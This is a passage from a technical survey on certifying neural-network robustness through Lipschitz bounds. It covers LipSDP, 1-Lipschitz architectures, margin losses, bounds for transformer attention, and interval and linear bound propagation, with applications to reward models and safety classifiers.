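Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, is NP-hard even with two layers. Their proof shows that an algorithm for computing it could also maximise a convex quadratic function over a cube, a known NP-hard problem. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the result from Euclidean distance to every p-norm.

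For three-layer networks, even approximating the Lipschitz constant to within a fixed factor is NP-hard. Deciding whether a two-layer network ever has a positive output is already NP-hard, and applying one more ReLU to that output gives a three-layer network that is zero everywhere exactly when the two-layer network is never positive. An approximation within any factor, however large, must be zero when the constant is zero and positive otherwise, so computing one would also decide whether the two-layer network ever has a positive output.

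These results concern the worst networks of a given size, and exact methods exist for small networks. LipMIP uses integer programming to find the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network for two common distances, but its running time can grow exponentially. A certificate doesn't need the exact constant, since any upper bound on it is sound.

### Semidefinite bounds

LipSDP, a 2019 method, gets a tighter bound by using the fact that an activation's output moves in the same direction as its input. If the input to a ReLU unit changes by v, its output changes by an amount between 0 and v.

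In the |x₁ + x₂| network, let d be the change in x₁ + x₂. The inputs to the two hidden units change by d and −d, so one output changes by z₁, between 0 and d, and the other by z₂, between −d and 0. These changes have opposite signs, so their sum is at most |d| in magnitude. Because |d| is at most √2 times the distance the input moves, the resulting bound is √2, which is the network's exact Lipschitz constant.

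LipSDP automates this kind of argument. For each unit it uses the inequality z(v − z) ≥ 0, which holds exactly when z lies between 0 and v. It gives each inequality a weight of zero or more, adds them up, and looks for the weights that prove the smallest t for which the squared change in the output is at most t times the squared change in the input. Then L ≤ √t. For a network with one hidden layer, weight matrices W₀ and W₁, and slopes between 0 and 1, the condition in Luo and colleagues' review becomes that the block matrix

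**[ −tI, W₀ᵀT ; TW₀, −2T + W₁ᵀW₁ ]**

has no positive eigenvalue, where T is a diagonal matrix holding the weights. Minimising t under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which solvers exist.

We can check the example by hand. Take both weights as 1, set t = 2, and write δ for the change in the input. The quadratic form that belongs to the matrix is then

(d² − 2‖δ‖²) − (z₁ − z₂ − d)².

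The bracket on the left is never positive because d² ≤ 2‖δ‖², and subtracting a square cannot make the total positive. The condition therefore holds, so LipSDP proves L ≤ √2, which is half the product bound.

LipSDP's bound can be far too large because the method uses only the range of possible slopes and ignores the biases. Kuang and colleagues give the example ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)), which is zero for every x but has a product bound of 1,000,000. LipSDP cannot improve on that bound, because its own bound must hold for every activation with slopes between 0 and 1. One such activation leaves its input unchanged, and with it the same weights multiply x by −1,000,000.

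The biases can matter just as much. Suppose a score is the sum of ten ramps, each built from two ReLU units and each rising from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 1. The score's maximum slope is 10 if all ten ramps rise over the same interval, and 1 if they rise one after another. These two networks differ only in their biases, so a method that ignores biases must give both a bound of at least 10. Kuang and colleagues prove that this looseness can grow in proportion to the number of units in a layer and can compound from layer to layer.

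LipSDP's other drawback is its cost. As *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) explains, the matrix in the condition grows with depth, so deep networks need a lot of time and memory. Several successors reduce this cost:

- **ECLipsE** replaces the single large condition by a sequence of smaller ones, layer by layer.
- *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) adds a separate slope range for every unit. If a ReLU unit stays on throughout some region of inputs, its slope there is exactly 1, and if it stays off the slope is 0. Narrower ranges give a tighter bound, but only for that region.
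- **EP-LipSDP** rewrites the problem in terms of eigenvalues and still reaches LipSDP's optimal bound.

How much these methods gain depends on the network. Kuang and colleagues took a three-layer network with 100 units per layer, trained on pictures of handwritten digits, for which the product bound was 26.78. ECLipsE lowered it to 17.88 in nearly five minutes, and they expected LipSDP to take several times longer. Searching for the best rescaling of the ReLU units lowered the product bound itself to 21.94 in 31 seconds, so more than half the gain came from rescaling. (In the |x₁ + x₂| network rescaling gains nothing, as 2√2 is already the best it can do.)

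### Building a network with a known constant

If a network's output changes sharply near its inputs, the certificates stay small even with a tighter estimate of its Lipschitz constant. Most recent work therefore designs networks to have a constant of at most 1.

If every layer has Lipschitz constant 1, the product bound is 1. For the bound to be tight, the layers should also be orthogonal, meaning that WᵀW = I. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so the bound isn't loosened by successive layers stretching different directions the most. ReLU can still shorten vectors by setting negative entries to zero, so many of these networks use activations that preserve length, such as absolute value or sorting.

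The score |x₁ + x₂| shows the difference this makes. The same function can be computed by rotating the input so that its first coordinate becomes (x₁ + x₂)/√2, taking the absolute value of that coordinate, and multiplying it by √2. The rotation and the absolute value each have constant 1 and the multiplication has constant √2, so the product bound is now exact and the function is easy to certify.

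Adding a penalty such as (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss pushes a layer's weight matrix W toward orthogonality. The squared norm here is the sum of the squared entries, so the penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal. But training also minimizes the rest of the loss, so W ends up only close to orthogonal, and a bound still requires computing the norms afterwards.

Kuang and colleagues penalise the product bound itself, strengthening the penalty when the bound is above a chosen target and weakening it when the bound is below. Many settings of a large network's weights compute nearly the same function, and training can move towards one with a smaller bound. The researchers tested ten targets from 10 to 100 on handwritten digits, using a network with sine and cosine activations. This network had the lowest training loss at seven targets, and an existing design called CPL had the lowest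 at the three smallest. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every target, so the differences in training loss hardly affected ordinary accuracy on this easy problem. The comparison did not include certified accuracy.

Reparameterisation removes the need for a penalty. Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and the layer uses W = Φ(θ), where Φ always gives a matrix of norm at most 1. One choice is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ has zeros on the diagonal and entries a and −a off it, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle a. Every training step requires evaluating Φ and differentiating through it, which is slow for large networks. Most of these designs need only W after training, so θ can be discarded.

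A third approach keeps W itself orthogonal throughout training. An ordinary gradient step would take W off the set of orthogonal matrices, so the optimiser removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set and multiplies W by a small rotation instead of adding an update to it. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduced the computation enough to make this practical for very large networks. The rotation is the exponential of a matrix A. Because learning rates are small, A is small too, and for the smallest steps I + A + A²/2 is a close enough approximation. The small errors add up, so at the end of every epoch (one pass through the training data) the program replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

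### Training for large margins

The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant L, so a network with L = 1 can still have useless certificates if its margins are tiny. Multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't help, because it multiplies both the margins and L by 100.

A classifier can have a large margin at an input without being robust there. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one picture for two classifiers. The standard network had a margin of 10.2 at the picture, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

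An input has a certified radius above ε exactly when its margin M is larger than √2 · Lε, where M is the correct class's score minus the best other score. The hinge loss turns that requirement into a training target:

**loss = max(0, √2 · Lε − M).**

With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the target margin is 0.71. An example with margin 0.5 has a loss of 0.21, and one with margin 1 has zero loss, so training concentrates on examples that lack a certificate. The target margin is Lε for a single score with a threshold and 2Lε for a reward model that ranks two responses.

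GloRo, the training method from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, applies cross-entropy loss to all the outputs and treats the "abstain" output described earlier as one more wrong answer. The loss is low only when the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by the full certified margin. A later variant, EMMA, adjusts the required margin for each example to the closest competing class. Another loss, logit annealing, gives less weight to examples whose margin is already ample, so that training focuses on the rest.

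A larger target radius usually lowers ordinary accuracy, because guaranteeing the predictions on some examples at that radius means misclassifying others near the decision boundary. The results below show the size of this drop.

### Results on images

The best published results for this approach are on images and do not carry over directly to reward models or text classifiers. Hu and colleagues built LipNeXt from orthogonal matrices, an activation that takes the absolute value of some coordinates, and a step that mixes neighbouring parts of the image by shifting some features horizontally or vertically. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length. They trained it with the EMMA loss.

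On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, they certified robustness at three Euclidean radii, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test pictures that the network classifies correctly. The other columns give certified robust accuracy, also as a percentage.

| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
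| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 million parameters | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 256 million, extra data | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| 512 million, extra data | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by about 2 levels out of 255 reaches the largest radius. At that radius, the best network in the table loses more than a third of its accuracy.

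The extra data are images from a generative model. Without them, enlarging the network from 64 to 256 million parameters improved clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. For the 256-million-parameter network, the extra images added 3 points of clean accuracy and almost 12 points of certified accuracy at the largest radius. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% certified robust accuracy, so the benefit of each additional image shrinks as the training set grows.

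AOL, an older design with 136 million parameters, certifies 49.0% at 108/255 without extra data, more than either LipNeXt network trained that way. But its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger pictures, Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for two radii. The network for radius 36/255, with 2 billion parameters, reached 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. The network for radius 1 reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, well above the 18.8% and 14.2% of an earlier network, LiResNet. At radius 36/255, the gain over the earlier BRONet depends on whether BRONet used generated pictures. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, certified 37.6% without them and 40.7% with them. LipNeXt used none on ImageNet and beat BRONet's better figure by half a point, with more than twenty times as many parameters.

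Making the network larger still helped. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, at radius 1, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped up to 64 layers, but 128 layers did no better than 64.

### What a 1-Lipschitz network can represent

It would be natural to blame the low figures on the constraint itself, but in principle a constant of 1 rules out very little. Suppose every harmful input is at least 2r away from every harmless one. Give each input the score

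s(x) = ½ · (distance to the nearest harmless input − distance to the nearest harmful input).

Each distance changes by at most as much as x moves, so s has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Since s is at least r on harmful inputs and at most −r on harmless ones, a threshold of 0 classifies all of them correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Some 1-Lipschitz function would therefore do far better than 22.4% at radius 1 on ImageNet, unless many pictures from different classes lie within a distance of 2 of each other.

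A network also has to be able to represent such a function. Brau and colleagues describe the main tool, a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem due to Anil and colleagues. It concerns a family of 1-Lipschitz functions on a compact set and makes two assumptions: the maximum and minimum of any two members are also in the family, and for any two points some member takes any pair of values that the Lipschitz condition allows there. The family can then approximate every 1-Lipschitz score f to within any tolerance τ > 0. The proof uses compactness twice, much as the Heine–Cantor proof did:

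1. Fix a point x. For every point y, some member of the family agrees with f at both x and y, and by continuity it stays below f + τ near y.
2. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the set. The minimum of the corresponding members is below f + τ everywhere and still equals f at x, so it is above f − τ near x.
3. Do this for every x. Again, finitely many neighbourhoods cover the set, and the maximum of the corresponding minima is within τ of f everywhere.

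Anil and colleagues proved that networks with a sorting activation, called GroupSort, form such a family. They measured distance by the largest change in any coordinate, and their result does not immediately extend to Euclidean distance. Plain ReLU networks with constrained norms cannot represent even an absolute value without losing slope, as in the |x₁ + x₂| example. Murari and colleagues (2025) showed that adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lets 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a compact set.

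Both results cover functions with a single output, as in a reward model or a two-way safety classifier. It is an open question whether they extend to functions with several outputs. The theorems also do not bound the size of the network or show that training will find the right weights.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, from *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2023), does involve size. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy training examples, each with d input numbers, more closely than the noise should allow. Then, up to constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least

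**√(nd / p).**

The law rests on several assumptions:

- The labels contain real noise, and the model's average squared error on the training data is below the noise level, so it has memorised some of the noise.
- The inputs are independent draws from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of a limited number of such distributions. Under isoperimetry, any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average on almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian data are the standard example.
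- The parameters are bounded, and a small change in them makes only a small change in the function.

The bound above comes from a counting argument. A function with constant L that is nearly flat on most inputs matches the random noise in n labels with probability only about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, ignoring logarithms. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

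If the robot-arm reward model had 200 readings per trajectory, 10,000 training examples and 20,000 parameters, then nd/p would be 100 and L would be at least of the order of 10. Reducing L to the order of 1 would require either around 2 million parameters or a model that does not fit the noise in its training labels. Avoiding fitting noise matters for reward models because people often disagree about which response is better, and a model that reproduces every individual judgement is fitting noise. The law is about squared error on numerical labels, so it is only a guide for comparisons.

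Real images and text may not satisfy isoperimetry in their full dimension, in which case it is unclear what value to use for d. The law also gives only a necessary condition, so adding parameters may not make a network more robust. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's certified accuracy at the larger radii fell when Hu and colleagues added parameters without adding data.

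## Transformers: a bound only on a bounded domain

Most reward models and safety classifiers for text are transformers, including Skywork-Reward-V2 and the guardrail classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama. The product bound in the previous section needs a finite Lipschitz constant for every layer. A standard attention layer has one only if its inputs stay within a bounded set.

### How attention works

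A transformer represents a text as a sequence of vectors x₁, …, xₙ, one for each token. An attention layer computes a new vector for each token i in three steps:

1. It takes the dot product of Qxᵢ with Kxⱼ for every token j and divides by √k, where Q and K are learned matrices with k rows.
2. The softmax function exponentiates these n numbers and divides each by their total, which gives positive weights Pᵢⱼ that add up to 1.
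3. The output for token i is the weighted average of the vectors Vxⱼ with weights Pᵢⱼ, where V is a third learned matrix.

In practice, each layer runs several of these "heads" in parallel and combines their outputs. Models that generate text use masked attention, where token i averages only over itself and earlier tokens.

The weights of a linear layer stay fixed after training, but the attention weights Pᵢⱼ depend on the input. Moving a token therefore changes both the vectors being averaged and their weights. The second effect can be very large when the tokens are far apart.

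### A slope that grows without limit

Take three one-dimensional tokens, 0, R and −R, and let Q, K and V all equal 1. If we move the first token from 0 to t, its dot products with the three tokens are t², tR and −tR, so its output is

**f(t) = (t·e^(t²) + R·e^(tR) − R·e^(−tR)) / (e^(t²) + e^(tR) + e^(−tR)).**

At t = 0 all three weights are 1/3 and the output is 0. Since the numerator is zero there, the slope of f is the numerator's slope, 1 + 2R², divided by the denominator, 3:

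**f′(0) = 2R²/3 + 1/3.**

The 1/3 term is the first token's own weight in the average. The 2R²/3 term comes from the shifting weights and equals the variance of the three tokens. The slope is 1 at R = 1 and about 6,667 at R = 100, where moving the first token by 0.01 takes its output from 0 to about 57.5.

Since R can be as large as we like, no single L covers every input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved this for attention layers of any size with non-zero weights, and for every p-norm. Their proof also sets one token to zero, which makes its weights equal whatever the other tokens are, and then spreads the other tokens out. Adding bias terms to the Q and K steps does not help. Attention multiplies tokens by tokens, which makes it steeper far from zero, as with x² earlier. Softmax isn't the cause, since Luo and colleagues give its Lipschitz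 constant as 1/2.

### Bounds on a ball

Attention is smooth, so the size of its derivative varies continuously with the input and has a maximum on any compact set. Attention therefore has a Lipschitz constant if every token vector has norm at most R. This argument shows that the constant exists but doesn't give its value. Kim and colleagues point out the further difficulty that each layer's inputs lie in a different compact set, which depends on the layers before it.

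Later work supplied numbers. Write A for KᵀQ/√k and ‖·‖ for the spectral norm. For a single head and n tokens of length at most R, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that

**L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).**

For masked attention, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1. In both cases the bound grows roughly as R² and as √n. In the three-token example with R = 100, the bound is about 62,000, roughly nine times the slope we found at one input.

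There are two alternatives:

- A bound that does not depend on n is ‖V‖(1 + 3‖A‖R²)e^(2‖A‖R²), which Castin and colleagues derive from earlier work. It becomes the better one only for extremely long sequences.
- *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives (1 + 8√n · D²‖KᵀQ‖)‖V‖ for attention without the division by √k. Here D limits the spectral norm of the whole input matrix. If all n tokens have length R and point the same way, D is R√n, and the bound then grows as n^1.5.

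For pretrained BERT and GPT-2, Castin and colleagues report values that put ‖A‖R² at roughly 100 or more. With ‖A‖R² = 100, ‖V‖ = 1 and n = 512 tokens, their first bound is about 7,800 for one head, and the bound that doesn't depend on n is about 10^89. The smaller BERT has twelve layers, and if each had a constant of 7,800, the product would be more than 10^46.

In the worst case, the slope does grow with length. If a large share of the tokens put nearly all their weight on one token, moving that token moves all of their outputs, and the combined Euclidean change is on the order of √n. Castin and colleagues built such inputs for BERT's attention layers and measured slopes that grew as √n. On extracts from *Alice in Wonderland* with up to 100 tokens, the growth was closer to n^(1/4), so a text 16 times as long had about twice the slope instead of four times. Pretrained GPT-2 could exceed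 even the √n rate, apparently because its longer inputs also had longer token vectors. This is consistent with the bound, which holds for a fixed R.

### What keeps the inputs bounded

The first layer's inputs each add a token vector to a position vector, both from finite tables. A finite table has a longest vector, so these inputs lie in a ball. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) concludes that assuming bounded inputs is no significant limitation in practice. A bound does exist at every layer, because each later layer is a continuous function of bounded inputs. But the radius can grow from layer to layer, and attention's Lipschitz constant grows with the square of the radius.

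Normalisation layers stop this growth. RMSNorm, common in recent language models, divides a token's vector by its length and multiplies it by √d, where d is the number of coordinates. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. With d = 768 and all scales equal to 1, every output has length √768, or about 27.7, whatever the length of the input vector. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates, then divides by their standard deviation. With either layer, R depends only on its learned parameters.

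The difficulty is then the normalisation, which is steep for short vectors. Two vectors of length 0.001 that point in opposite directions are 0.002 apart, but RMSNorm maps them to points about 55 apart. The function isn't continuous at zero. LayerNorm has the same problem when a token's coordinates are nearly equal.

Programs usually add a small constant κ under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. This makes the layer Lipschitz, with a maximum slope of 1/√κ when the learned scales are 1. For the common choice κ = 10⁻⁵, that is about 316. The product bound for a transformer with 24 blocks and two normalisation layers in each could therefore include a factor of 316^48, or about 10^120. The slope at ordinary inputs is much lower, about 1 for a vector whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, but only a local guarantee can use this lower value.

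### The effect of depth

Depth alone can make a global bound useless, even when the layers have small Lipschitz constants. Each transformer block has a residual connection, so if the block's own computation has constant 1, the sum x + block(x) can have constant 2, as it does when block(x) = x.

If each of 24 blocks at most doubles a change, the bound is 2^24, or about 17 million. A score tolerance of η = 0.1 then allows an input error of only 6 × 10⁻⁹. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so rounding the input could introduce a larger error than the certificate allows.

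A weighted average avoids the doubling. In a network with N blocks, each block's input x becomes ((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x), which has constant 1 if the block does. Even if each of 24 blocks had constant 2, the product would be (1 + 1/24)^24, or about 2.7. But the blocks contain attention, so their constants stay small only while the token vectors stay short.

### Training with an enforced constant

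Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep the whole bound small throughout training. They used the weighted average, removed all normalisation layers, and divided the attention scores by the vector dimension instead of its square root. With that division and a further factor of 1/3, attention has Lipschitz constant 1 as long as its input vectors have size at most 1. A vector's size here is the root mean square of its coordinates, and the distance between two sequences is the size of the largest difference between corresponding tokens.

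After each training step, they reduced any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen limit. Some runs rescaled the whole matrix ("spectral normalisation"), and others shrank mainly the directions that the matrix stretched too much ("soft cap" and "hard cap"). They trained with the optimiser Muon, whose updates have a known maximum norm, so the soft cap can provably keep a matrix's norm below the limit.

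The models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of internet text. Accuracy is the share of tokens predicted correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap 1, spectral normalisation | 10 | 21.2% |
| Cap 8, hard cap | 10^105 | 34.8% |
| Cap 8, soft cap | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| Cap 8, spectral normalisation | 10^134 | 36.2% |
| Cap 16, spectral normalisation, four times the training text | 10^264 | 39.5% |
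| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% |

Only the first bound could support a certificate. With a bound of 10^264, an output tolerance of 0.1 allows an input error of only 10^-265. The true constant may be much smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from its worst case, but small values on a sample of text do not give an upper bound on the constant.

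A much smaller three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its accuracy is not comparable with the larger model's because the two were measured on different texts. Its validation loss was better than a published baseline's, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. None of these models is a reward model or safety classifier, and making a two-way decision may need less capacity than predicting the next token.

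Even a bound of 10 allows a change in the text to change the output a lot. Training capped the length of each token's input vector at 1, so two tokens with perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart, and swapping one for the other could change the output by up to about 14. The guarantee is useful for small numerical errors in the vectors, but it is useful for a word swap only if the two words' vectors are close together.

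### Replacing dot-product attention

Kim and colleagues changed the attention formula instead. Their L2 attention makes each weight proportional to the exponential of minus the squared distance between Qxᵢ and Kxⱼ, so distant tokens get almost no weight. In the three-token example, the slope at zero becomes

**(1 + 4R²e^(−R²)) / (1 + 2e^(−R²)),**

which never exceeds about 1.65 for any R. The general proof requires Q and K to be the same matrix. The resulting bound holds without any limit on the inputs but still depends on length. It grows about as fast as log n when distance is the largest change in any coordinate, and as √n · log n for Euclidean distance.

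In their tests on predicting the next character of newspaper text, switching to L2 attention had little effect on the best test loss. With a fixed learning rate, it was 1.017 for ordinary attention with 8 layers and 1.008 for L2 attention with 12 (lower is better). Dividing each L2 layer by its bound, to force its Lipschitz constant below 1, gave a loss of 1.246 with 2 layers and 1.029 with 16. Ordinary attention failed to train beyond 10 layers, while both alternatives trained with 18. These are small models from 2020, and the bounds cover only the attention layers.

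LipsFormer replaces every component that lacks a Lipschitz constant. It uses cosine similarity instead of the dot product, a normalisation that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and weighted residual connections. But it does not constrain the weights during training. A LipsFormer that Newhouse and colleagues trained for comparison had a Lipschitz bound of 10^130 and an accuracy of 30.1%. They also note that LipsFormer's official code may set the small constant in one normalisation step to zero, in which case no bound would hold.

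Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image models. They consider Lipschitz transformers currently better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

### Certificates for a single module

Some parts of a transformer are easy to bound. A language model's last step takes the dot product of the context vector, which represents the text so far, with a vector for each word in the vocabulary. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Lipschitz constant of each word's score is at most the length of the longest word vector. In a reward model that ends in a single linear layer, the constant is the length of that layer's weight vector. It is harder to bound how far a change in the text can move the context vector.

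Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, avoid the worst case and certify behaviour under random changes. Their certificates apply to any module, from a single layer to the whole model, and assume the following:

- There is a fixed, finite list of m inputs.
- The perturbations are random and not chosen by an attacker. In the simplest version, each of the n input numbers changes independently by at most c. A more general version drops independence and the limit c.
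- For every input on the list, the average change in the module's output is at most C.
- The module either has a known Lipschitz constant γ, or its output change has a variance of at most V.

With probability at least 1 − φ, the output then changes by less than

**η = C + cγ√(2n · ln(2m/φ))** or **η = C + √(Vm/φ),**

depending on which part of the last assumption holds.

The first formula is no better than the worst-case bound if γ refers to Euclidean distance. Changing n numbers by at most c each moves the input by at most c√n, so the output cannot change by more than cγ√n, whether the perturbation is random or not. With m = 70 and φ = 0.05, the values in one of their experiments, the random term alone is about four times cγ√n. The formula can help for other distances, such as the sum of the absolute changes, where the worst case is cγn.

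The second formula needs no Lipschitz constant, so it can be used with ordinary attention, but it is loose. With the same m and φ, it allows for a change of C plus 37 standard deviations. In practice, C and V must also be estimated from sampled perturbations, so the result's reliability depends on the sample.

Zhou and colleagues also certify decisions by checking whether an example's margin exceeds the expected shift plus an allowance for random variation. They tested three language models on classification tasks, with random changes to the prompt's format or text, such as typing errors and invisible characters. They then "debiased" the models by fitting a linear correction that subtracts the predicted average shift from the output. The table gives the average percentage of examples certified from the variance when up to 10% of each example's perturbed versions may fail.

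| Model | Format changes | After debiasing | Text changes | After debiasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9 | 17.4 | 20.7 | 29.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.9 | 36.4 | 8.8 | 13.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.4 | 55.7 | 32.4 | 63.8 |

Debiasing lowered accuracy on unchanged prompts by 3% to 5% on average for the format tasks and by 1% to 16% for the text tasks. In a check on perturbed versions of the certified examples, the models classified nearly all correctly.

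The method suits a reward model or classifier whose inputs contain ordinary typing errors, provided the sampled errors resemble the real ones. Each certificate requires the unperturbed prompt, which a deployed system may never receive. Zhou and colleagues can extend the guarantee to new prompts from the same distribution, but then certify fewer of them. The certificates give little protection against an attacker. If 10% of the versions of a harmful message get past a filter, an attacker who keeps sending random versions needs about ten attempts on average.

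## Bounding the score around one input by propagating ranges

A global bound has to cover the point in the domain where the score changes fastest. Near one input, many hidden units stay on or stay off, and a method that uses this can often prove a much tighter bound. Bound propagation takes a box of inputs, such as all those within ε of the received input in every coordinate, and computes a range that contains every score in the box. This gives a local guarantee whose score error η is the distance from s(x) to the farther end of the range.

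### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every value the network calculates. If the inputs to a linear layer have centre c and vary by at most r in each coordinate, the outputs have centre Wc + b and vary by at most |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The program then applies ReLU to both limits. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

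The network |x₁ + x₂| from earlier gives the input (0.5, 0.3) a score of 0.8. Its score is s = p + q, where p = ReLU(w), q = ReLU(−w) and w = x₁ + x₂. If each coordinate can move by up to 0.1, w lies between 0.6 and 1.0. So does p, while q stays at 0, so the score's range is exactly [0.6, 1.0]. The product bound, which is 4 for this distance, gives 0.8 ± 0.4 because it also allows for changes in q that cannot happen here.

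If each input can move by up to 0.5, w lies between −0.2 and 1.8. Then p is between 0 and 1.8, q is between 0 and 0.2, and adding the limits gives [0, 2.0] for p + q. The true range is [0, 1.8]. The computed upper bound is too high because p reaches 1.8 only when w = 1.8 and q reaches 0.2 only when w = −0.2, but adding the intervals ignores that p and q depend on the same w.

Interval propagation loses far more precision in larger networks. Suppose two successive linear layers have random weights of +1 and −1, with n units between them. An input's overall effect on an output is then a sum of n random signs, typically about √n in size. Interval propagation adds the absolute values instead, which gives n. With 100 units the range is about ten times too wide, and each further layer of this kind makes the overestimate about ten times larger. This example has no activation functions, so the excess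 width comes entirely from ignoring correlations between the units.

### Linear relaxation

The remedy is to carry formulas in the inputs instead of plain numbers. Linear layers then cause no loss at all. A ReLU unit whose input v stays positive throughout the box outputs v, and one whose input stays negative outputs 0, so these "stable" units are exact too. Only an unstable unit, whose input ranges from some l < 0 to some u > 0, needs an approximation. Two straight lines enclose it:

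**αv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.**

CROWN, a method from 2018, works backward from the output, replacing each hidden unit with its upper or lower linear bound, depending on the sign of the weight that multiplies it, until only the inputs are left. The resulting bound is a linear function of the inputs, so its extreme values over a box lie at corners that are easy to find.

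In the example with ±0.5, the upper lines are 0.9w + 0.18 for p and −0.1w + 0.18 for q. Their sum, 0.8w + 0.36, is at most 1.8, which is the true maximum. If the score had a blocking threshold of 1.9, this bound would certify the input, but the interval bound of 2.0 would not.

The lower bound depends on α. CROWN's usual rule sets α to 1 for a unit whose range is mostly positive and to 0 otherwise, which gives w + 0, with a minimum of −0.2. Its successor α-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient ascent. With equal slopes for p and q, the two terms cancel and the lower bound becomes 0, the true minimum. Every permitted α gives a sound bound, so poor tuning can only loosen it.

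Relaxation isn't always exact. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Its true maximum is 2, but intervals give a bound of 3 and the linear bounds above give 2.5. The paper's method uses zonotopes, which carry linear expressions forwards through the network and add one new error term for each unstable unit. It gives a bound of 3 in the worked example because the error term's range is twice as wide as necessary.

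Three things make relaxations looser as networks grow:

- **Input dimension.** Small changes add up across coordinates. With 3,072 colour values, weights of ±0.02 and ε = 1/255, each value moves a unit's input by less than 0.0001, but together they can move it by 0.24. More units then straddle zero.
- **Width.** Each unstable unit has a gap between its two lines, as large as a/2 when its input ranges from −a to a. The next layer may have to add up the gaps of all its inputs.
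- **Depth.** Those gaps widen the ranges in the next layer, which makes more units unstable and their gaps larger.

Cullen and colleagues describe intervals as more general than relaxations but usually looser. Intervals also take so little compute that developers can calculate them at every training step and penalise wide ranges, which produces networks that are easier to verify.

### Branch and bound

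When the bound is too loose to settle the question, a verifier can split an unstable unit into two cases, on and off, and bound each separately. In the ±0.5 example, the split is at w = 0. For w between 0 and 1.8, q is 0 and the score is between 0 and 1.8. For w between −0.2 and 0, p is 0 and the score is between 0 and 0.2. Together the cases give [0, 1.8], so with the split, even plain intervals give the exact range.

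In a larger network, the condition that defines a case usually cuts across the box at an angle, and the bound has to account for it. β-CROWN adds a multiple of the condition to the linear bound. Where w ≤ 0, for example, the score is −w, whose minimum over the whole box is −1.8. Adding w, which is never positive in this case, cannot raise the expression. The sum is 0, so 0 is a valid lower bound on the score. The program searches for the multiplier that gives the tightest bound, which is 1 in this example.

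Splitting also tightens the bound of 2.5 for Athavale and colleagues' network. The score is 2x₁ if x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ otherwise, and neither can exceed 2.

A verifier repeats this splitting, closing each case it can prove and stopping if it finds a counterexample. Once every unit in a case is fixed, the network is linear there and a linear program gives the exact answer. Branch and bound on a ReLU network is therefore complete, given enough time. With 50 unstable units there can be 2^50 cases, or about 10^15, although good bounds usually close most of them early.

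### Why complete verification is hard

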